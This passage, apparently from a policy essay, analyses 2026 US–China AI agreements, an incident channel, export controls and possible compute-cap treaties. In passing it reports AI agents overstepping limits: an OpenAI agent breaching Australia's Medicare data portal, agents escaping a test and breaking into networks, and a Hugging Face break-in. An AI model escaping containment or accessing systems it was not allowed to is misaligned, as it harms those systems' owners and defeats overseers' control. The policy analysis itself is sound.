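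By September, some of the strongest warnings about AI came from people inside the companies developing it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over the risks the company was taking, and that a senior safety researcher there put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was slowing development too. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI.

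### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington the same day for a three-day visit. The previous weekend, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. At that meeting, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to the political scientist Erica Lonergan in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had also held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

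Trump played all this down. On 24 September he wrote in a post that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the same day that the two governments were nevertheless discussing guardrails in private.

The White House announced the result late on 25 September, and Beijing followed the next day. Their announcements, which appear together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November 2026".

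The U.S. and China used different terms for AI. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", or SI, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses this term for all AI, however simple. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it AI.

The bigger gap is in how the channel would work. Berkowitz points out that neither government has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what it would have to tell the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By comparison, the 1963 hotline memorandum named the cities its cable would pass through.

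A government also can't warn its rival about an incident its own companies have not reported. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Although Australia is a close American ally, nobody told its government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes described the talks as still due. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the remarks by Bessent that Reuters reported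 afterwards mention a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round. Neither government has published any result from the round, such as a shared testing method or a definition of an incident.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after the summit announcement, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Accord is an agreement between a government and its own companies, so it has no close equivalent in nuclear history. The safeguards the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963 were also a domestic bargain, but they protected the weapons programme from a treaty, whereas the Accord is meant to make AI companies more careful.

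The commitments became more definite in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

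The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The first statement covers every military decision made with AI, which could include when a drone changes course or which incoming missile a ship shoots down first. The second covers only major actions, so it would not apply to most battlefield uses. Bessent used the narrower version again later in the interview, and it is probably closer to what the leaders meant.

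"Involved" is also a weak word. If software picks 500 targets in an hour and an officer has to approve each one, the officer has about seven seconds per target and can do little more than trust the software. That would count as human involvement, though it would be hard to say that the officer made the decisions.

China has not published the same understanding. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or minimum guardrails. It presents human control as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as something Trump accepted. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge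 of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The September agreement requires less than the November ones, but it is firmer because both governments published its terms in nearly identical words. The evidence of an agreement in Shenzhen comes from two Americans' accounts of a private conversation.

### Chips and export controls in the same weeks

Both governments also took steps to compete that autumn, and these steps were much more detailed than their agreements. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, the new limits extend to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting had let Chinese developers use chips they could not buy, which made it a permitted channel in Gerard Smith's sense.

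Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to build their own, and he thought they were probably many years behind. He also argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

China had proposed its own controls on 16 October, covering exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and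 that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These measures restrict what the other side can get. Neither government has agreed to limit what it builds itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Interim Agreement, or to cap its own training compute. The chip rules may slow Chinese AI, but they are part of the competition. They also give China a reason to develop its own chips faster, which would eventually make the American rules less effective.

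The restrictions did not stop the two leaders from meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm encounter despite new friction over chips, and the two expected to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That separation is a good reason to expect the understanding to last, but it also suggests that it was not meant to slow the race.

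### The four tests

The four tests used for the nuclear treaties (compliance, trend, counterfactual and main competition) mostly give either no result or a negative one here. The main competition is to build more capable AI and secure the computing power it requires. In September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

| | Compliance | Trend | Counterfactual | Main competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
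| Dialogue and incident channel | one round held, the next uncertain | no visible change | the channel may be new, the talks are not | not limited |
| White House Accord | first deadline is 31 December | too early | audits may be a real change | covers American companies only |
| Humans in military decisions | outsiders can't check it | unknown | close to existing positions | might limit some uses of AI, not its development |
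| "Minimum guardrails" | no terms to comply with | none | none | not limited |

Compliance is usually the easiest test to apply, but it may be the hardest for the military understanding. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer approved a strike or a program launched it, because the missile looks the same either way. Inspectors would have to examine the software and the chain of command, and they would learn a great deal about how to defeat both. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that rivals will refuse such inspections.

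The incident channel has a different weakness. Neither country has published a requirement to report anything, so a government that kept quiet about a serious incident would not clearly be breaking the agreement. It would also have reasons to keep quiet, since an alert would embarrass its companies and might show its rival what their models can do.

The dialogue had precedents. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, according to Lonergan, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Shenzhen understanding would extend this commitment to major military operations in general. That could matter, but a 2012 Pentagon directive already required human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, so the United States may have promised only what it intended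 to do anyway.

The Accord has the best chance of passing this test. Outside auditors could find problems that a company would rather not report, and without a deadline, a company under commercial pressure might not have hired them by the end of the year. But the companies' leaders were already worried enough in September to announce slowdowns, so some might have hired auditors anyway. Much will depend on what the auditors get to see and whether anyone publishes their findings.

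None of the agreements limits the main competition. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The companies' own slowdowns came closer to a limit than anything the governments signed, but they were voluntary, and Amodei worried that Chinese companies would use the time to catch up.

### Whether these are arms control

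Lonergan calls the dialogue and channel in the September agreement confidence-building measures. She thinks they should be judged by whether they reduce secrecy and make it less likely that an accident or misunderstanding leads to conflict. She argues against judging them as arms control because they would not restrain either country's innovation or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

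She sees two pressures on both governments. Each expects AI to bring military advantages, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, and China's latest five-year plan includes the aim to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But each also fears how AI might affect decisions about nuclear weapons. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". Confidence-building measures address that fear without requiring either side to give up the advantages.

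Her classification is right for September, mainly because the agreement bans nothing. The lack of enforcement is a weaker reason, since the LTBT had no enforcement body either and was still arms control because it banned something both sides had been doing. The Shenzhen understanding, which came two weeks after her article, is harder to classify. A rule that no major operation may start without a human would limit how a country can use its weapons, which goes beyond a hotline. But only one side has described the rule, and there is no text and no way to check compliance, so it is hardly arms control yet.

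The channel could be useful as a confidence-building measure. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped a test, as OpenAI's did, and broke into an American hospital network. American investigators might trace the attack to China and conclude that the Chinese military was behind it. A prompt warning from Beijing could prevent a dangerous response, if American officials believed it. They would have some reason to doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

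The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon reported that China's defence minister had declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two governments seem aware of this problem, as they agreed in September to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

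Analysts who value these steps mostly make modest claims about them. Those cited by CBS News acknowledged that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Some who spoke to ABC News expected small steps to lead towards closer diplomacy as AI use spreads. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more cautious. She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

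The plan to compare testing methods is the most promising part of the dialogue. If American and Chinese officials learned to measure a model's dangerous abilities in the same way, later negotiators could build on that, as arms negotiators built on SALT's definitions. But the test ban that followed the hotline is a poor precedent for expecting a treaty soon, because diplomats had already spent eight years negotiating it.

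### Whether the incidents caused the agreements

The timing suggests that the incidents had some influence on the agreement. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, the warnings from the companies in September, and the agreement on an incident channel at the end of that month. ABC News reports that the executives' remarks helped create the conditions for the summit. Eleven days before the announcement, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that AI was at the top of the agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks.

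The channel also closely fits the incidents, since it is meant for serious accidents involving a country's own models, and several American companies had just had such accidents. In the week of the summit, OpenAI itself called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about AI threats. The events of the summer probably had something to do with Bessent's proposal.

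The case is weaker for the other agreements. The understanding on military decisions addresses a different danger than agents escaping a test, and it grew out of the Biden–Xi statement, which came 20 months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Trump and Xi were already due to meet several times in 2026, largely to discuss trade, and would probably have said something about AI without the incidents. The incidents probably mattered more for the Accord, because it is aimed at the companies whose models caused them, but the companies and the White House may have had other reasons to sign it.

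The comparison with Cuba is also limited because the 1962 crisis was a direct confrontation between the two governments, and each had seen how badly the other could misread it. The known incidents of 2026 were failures at American companies, and neither government had threatened the other over them. They were alarming enough to put AI on the agenda of a summit, but Trump still announced on its main day that he wanted no new guardrails. So the 2026 agreements are better evidence of how governments respond to a moderate scare than of how they would respond to a disaster.

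The date of the first American proposal for an incident channel would help show whether the incidents led to it. If officials had drafted the proposal before July, the incidents probably only sped it up, as the Cuban crisis did with the hotline. If nobody had suggested such a channel before the break-ins, the break-ins were the main cause.

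## Whether an AI agreement would leave the main competition open

The agreements of 2026 put no limit on what the United States or China builds. If another shock pushed the two countries into a stronger agreement, they might well cap training compute, because large training runs are hard to hide. A leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity to train, and Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event". Each country could hope to count the other's training runs, much as satellites were once used to count missile silos.

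Gerard Smith's 1969 warning would apply to this cap, because developers could still compete in whatever it did not count. MIRVs let each country put more warheads on each launcher. AI companies similarly already have several ways to get more out of each unit of training compute, and outsiders can see very little of that work.

### What a training cap would not count

Better algorithms and data are probably the largest gap in a cap on compute. Suppose a company has reached the cap and then finds a method that gets the same results from half the calculations. It can now train a model that would previously have taken twice the permitted compute. Researchers describe this as doubling the company's effective compute, the compute it uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

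Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities but took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. Under a cap, developers could still distil the largest models they had built before it took effect.

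A training cap also does not limit inference, the computing a model uses once it is trained. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and Daley points out that this can add new abilities without a new training run. Companies can also run more copies of a model, which matters because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the number of automated researchers depends on the compute available to run them, not on the compute that trained them. A company at the cap could therefore move chips from training to inference, use its existing models to develop better algorithms, and apply the results in its next permitted run.

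The last gap is models that companies use but do not release. In early December Anthropic disclosed results for three such models, dating from August, September and November 2026. The November model was clearly stronger than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap on all training would cover these models, but only if inspectors knew about the runs. A rule about released products would be easier to check but would miss these models.

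According to the same article, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far fewer. This complicates the choice of a cap, because one set at 10²⁶ at the start of the year would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

### Five years under a cap

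The size of the first gap depends on how fast efficiency improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which means it doubles about every eight months. If governments froze the largest training run at its present size for five years, the term of the Interim Agreement, efficiency would double about 7.5 times. Developers would end the freeze with about 180 times as much effective compute, without having broken it.

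Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is a little lower. It combines four earlier measurements into a growth rate of 0.92 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 2.5 each year and about 100 over five years. But the plausible range for the rate runs from 0.42 to 2.02, so the five-year factor could be anywhere from about 8 to about 24,000.

Other estimates are higher. An Epoch AI author guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at everything. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers cut the compute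 needed to match an existing model.

| Estimate of efficiency | Gain per year | Gain over a five-year cap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every eight months | 2.8 times | about 180 times |
| Tadepalli, central estimate | 2.5 times | about 100 times |
| Tadepalli, range | 1.5 to 7.5 times | 8 to 24,000 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| MIRI, matching existing models | 60 times | nearly 800 million times |

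The rates behind the bottom rows may not last five years, so those rows are not forecasts. Tadepalli's figure mainly measures how much less compute a running model needs to reach a fixed score on science questions, which makes it better evidence about inference. It suggests that the same chips could do about 100 times as much inference work after five years.

Even if effective compute grew by a factor of 100 over five years under the cap, progress would be slower than without one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. If that continued while efficiency grew 2.5 times a year, effective compute would grow 12.5 times a year and increase by a factor of 100 in about 22 months, rather than five years. At Epoch AI's faster rate for efficiency, five years under the cap would bring about as much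 progress as three years without it.

On these numbers, a compute cap would constrain AI more than the launcher freeze constrained the United States. The cap would have less effect if companies' training runs were already close to the size they wanted. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

A cap might also slow the search for better algorithms, because some of them help much more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have come from a few old ideas that helped more as companies used more compute, rather than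 from a steady flow of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to distort the result. This is a guess about private data, which Davidson asks the companies to publish.

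There is also evidence that efficiency is now improving faster than the older data suggest. In November OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, before any further training, predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that this measure had improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that efficiency gains, rather than more compute, account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

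These gains would also make cheating easier. If a forbidden model takes 10,000 chips to train when the cap begins, it would take about 100 five years later at Tadepalli's rate. Missile silos did not shrink this way, but AI inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters to stay equally confident that no one was cheating. A cluster of 100 chips would fit in an ordinary office building.

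### Limiting what training produces

One answer is to limit the result of training instead of the compute that goes into it, much as arms negotiators moved from limiting launchers to limiting warheads. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something like this on 22 November, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

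Better algorithms and data lower perplexity, so they would count against this limit. But perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it does not register reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, and adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

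Companies could also manipulate their models' perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would treat every Z in the test as impossible. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Perplexity is hard to compare even when companies are honest. Models read text in short pieces, and Anthropic cuts words into more pieces than OpenAI does, which makes its perplexity per piece look lower.

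Larsen and colleagues worry most that, during the limit, companies would keep discovering better methods that they could not yet use in pretraining, and would use them all at once if the limit lapsed or somebody broke it. A precedent is the burst of nuclear tests in 1961–62, which followed a three-year pause. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain time, but they would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well.

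### What a six-week delay is worth

A real example of restraint shows how hard it is to judge a limit by its size. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

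The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, simulated the delay's effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so it could use what it learned when pretraining began.

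The simulation gives larger effects for a different rule, in which companies wait before using a new model for AI research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

This comparison favors the waiting periods because they apply repeatedly, while Anthropic's delay happened once. The 60–90-day estimate also assumes that companies apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption Lifland calls generous. All these numbers come from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who want a much longer slowdown.

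Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks may matter a good deal to a company's position against its competitors while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. Governments would need to apply the counterfactual test to any limit they negotiated, by asking how much it would change when somebody builds such a model.

### When accidents have produced treaties

People who expect an AI shock to produce only shallow agreements can cite other technologies as well as the Cuban missile crisis. The most encouraging case is Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. Within five months of the explosion, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping each other afterwards.

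Other nuclear accidents led to much less international action. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, and the United States dealt with it through its own regulators. Fukushima, in 2011, received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

Several conditions that helped after Chernobyl are missing or incomplete for AI.

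| Condition | Chernobyl | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted body able to draft a treaty | the International Atomic Energy Agency, with both blocs as members | no equivalent |
| A clear cause | yes | yes, because the companies confirmed it |
| Serious harm across borders | fallout over much of Europe | some foreign systems breached, but no disaster |
| Shared interests | every neighbour wanted early warning | both powers fear accidents, and both want to lead |
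| A solution ready to sign | yes, for warning and assistance | yes for warnings, less so for limits |

A few famous cases can't prove that each condition is necessary, but they suggest that a worse AI incident would not be enough by itself, since severity appears only once in the table. Even after Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn and help each other, but this didn't require anyone to close a reactor. The American and Chinese incident channel is similar but has no binding text.

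The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the main counterexample. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Little happened internationally until scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol two years later, and it eventually phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. But by then the United Nations had already done preparatory work for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, so countries could give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators. Nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that would give a government the same military and economic advantages.

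### Starting small

The Montreal Protocol is also the best precedent for starting with a shallow deal. The original text required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and governments strengthened it three years later to require a complete phase-out. Negotiators on nuclear testing took 33 years to get from a partial ban to a full one.

Several proposals for AI follow the same approach. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States might limit its own companies first and then seek an international deal. American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American algorithms to steal. Larsen and colleagues hope that a perplexity limit, despite its faults, would give companies a standard they could improve.

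Daley proposes starting with even less. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it. This would reduce the danger of surprise without limiting how large the runs could be. Meanwhile, experts from both countries could test monitoring tools together. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear testing and developed much of the system that the full test ban later adopted, though the work took two decades.

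AI negotiators would have far less time. If training efficiency grew 2.5-fold each year, they would have to lower a compute cap by 60 per cent every year to hold effective compute steady. A treaty that needed ratification for each change could not keep up. The first agreement would need to let a technical body adjust the cap, a power that rival governments may be reluctant to delegate.

### A treaty that tries to close every gap

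MIRI's researchers conclude that narrow limits would fail and that governments should stop the advance towards superintelligence altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

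Some models that anyone could download in 2025 took more calculations to train than the upper threshold allows. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

The draft then deals with the channels that a simple cap would leave open.

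| Gap | Rule in the draft | How governments would check |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence | interviews and whistleblowers |
| More inference | monitored chips, with existing models still available | checks on whether chips are running old models or training new ones |
| Secret models | a search for existing chips and tracking of new ones | intelligence agencies, electricity use and inspections at short notice |
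| Countries outside the treaty | export controls and sanctions, and disruption of projects if necessary | the same intelligence work abroad |

The research ban is the most radical rule, but the threshold would not stay effective without it. If better methods made training 2.5 times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ calculations would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ in about five years. Developers could then train models as capable as the leading ones of 2026 without exceeding the threshold.

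This breadth would make more kinds of activity look suspicious, an advantage Smith claimed for his own plan to freeze missiles. An undeclared building full of chips would itself be evidence of a violation. But a new algorithm may begin as a few lines in a researcher's notebook, so governments would have to question scientists about their ideas and decide which ordinary research was forbidden. Governments could use those powers to suppress much else, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also accept that countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and sensitive information might leak.

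The hardest problem for rival governments would probably be that inspections could reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman argued that states refuse inspections that reveal too much, and Daley applies the argument to data centres. The same chips may serve customers, analyse intelligence and support the armed forces. An inspector who checks a training run could learn how fast the country can assemble computing power and where its weak points are. Better software would help inspectors detect cheating, but also infer secrets from harmless-looking records.

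Chips may be able to prove cryptographically that a run stayed within the limit, without revealing anything else about it. The sensor at the Soviet factory gate similarly identified banned missiles without exposing the design of permitted ones. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but Daley says it "remains conjecture" whether this would work against a determined state.

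Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign soon, and they too would begin with smaller steps, under a staged plan that builds up to the full treaty. The disagreement is about whether to stop there. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by just the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

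In July 2026 the AI Futures Project also proposed a long international slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it safely could.

### The case for no limits

Others think governments should not try to hold AI back at all. Improve the News' *anthropic urges ai labs to pause frontier development* summarises their argument that predictions of disaster depend on a chain of doubtful assumptions, that governments can't sensibly regulate what nobody has built, and that a pause would be dangerous because people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems.

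The last point has some force. The companies discovered several of the break-ins of 2026 because they were testing what their models could do, and a ban on stronger models would also have prevented anyone from learning how those models fail. But the same incidents show that testing can cause harm. The argument is also a better reason to continue safety work than to train each new model as soon as possible.

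Amodei shares part of this position but also asks for regulation. In the announcement of 30 November, Amodei wrote that a general pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This argument depends on China refusing a deal or cheating on one. If the United States and China both stopped and could verify it, neither would build advanced AI first. Doubt that verification can work is therefore a stronger argument against a halt than Chinese competition alone.

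### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over weapons they owned, so Kennedy could end American open-air tests by giving an order. A treaty on AI would have to bind private companies through national laws, and Daley lists laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers among those who would have to carry it out. Each has its own secrets and a commercial reason to look for loopholes. But companies sometimes volunteer information that governments would have classified. Pachocki published a graph of recent progress to help OpenAI's competitors design a limit, which no Soviet weapons designer could have done for the Americans.

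AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. Amodei estimates that American companies are, in most cases, no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The test ban talks took eight years. In that time the lead in AI could change hands several times, and a treaty based on the technology that existed when talks began could be irrelevant by the time it was signed.

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces, with more launchers on the Soviet side and more warheads on the American side, so both could accept similar ceilings. The United States and China have no agreed measure of parity in AI. A cap at the level of the best American model would let Chinese companies catch up, while a lower cap would require the Americans to give up capabilities they already had. American leaders would probably resist both, just as the Pentagon resisted equal limits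 on missile defence while it believed it had a technological lead.

The most important difference between the nuclear and AI competitions may be how much a country gains by getting ahead. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more missiles added little to their security. But some people think the first country to build much more capable AI could gain a lead that its rival would never close. Daley warns that if the leading country believed this, it would have no reason to accept even monitoring, because an early warning would help only its rival.

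Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, with the numbers used earlier (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 2), a deal was possible when G, the prize for successful cheating, was worth 5. If G rises above about 10.6, no deal is possible even if every failed attempt is certain to be caught. Cheaper training also makes a deal harder, because it raises λ, the chance that a secret project succeeds. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, no deal is possible even with G at 5.

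An AI shock could also have the opposite effect by raising S, the total that both sides save by having a deal. If a serious accident convinced both governments that the race could end in a disaster for everyone, avoiding the race would be worth more to them. Doubling S to 4, with λ back at 0.2, would raise the largest prize that a deal could withstand from about 10.6 to 20.6. The incidents of 2026 do not seem to have changed either government's view that much, since both still describe AI mainly as something to win.
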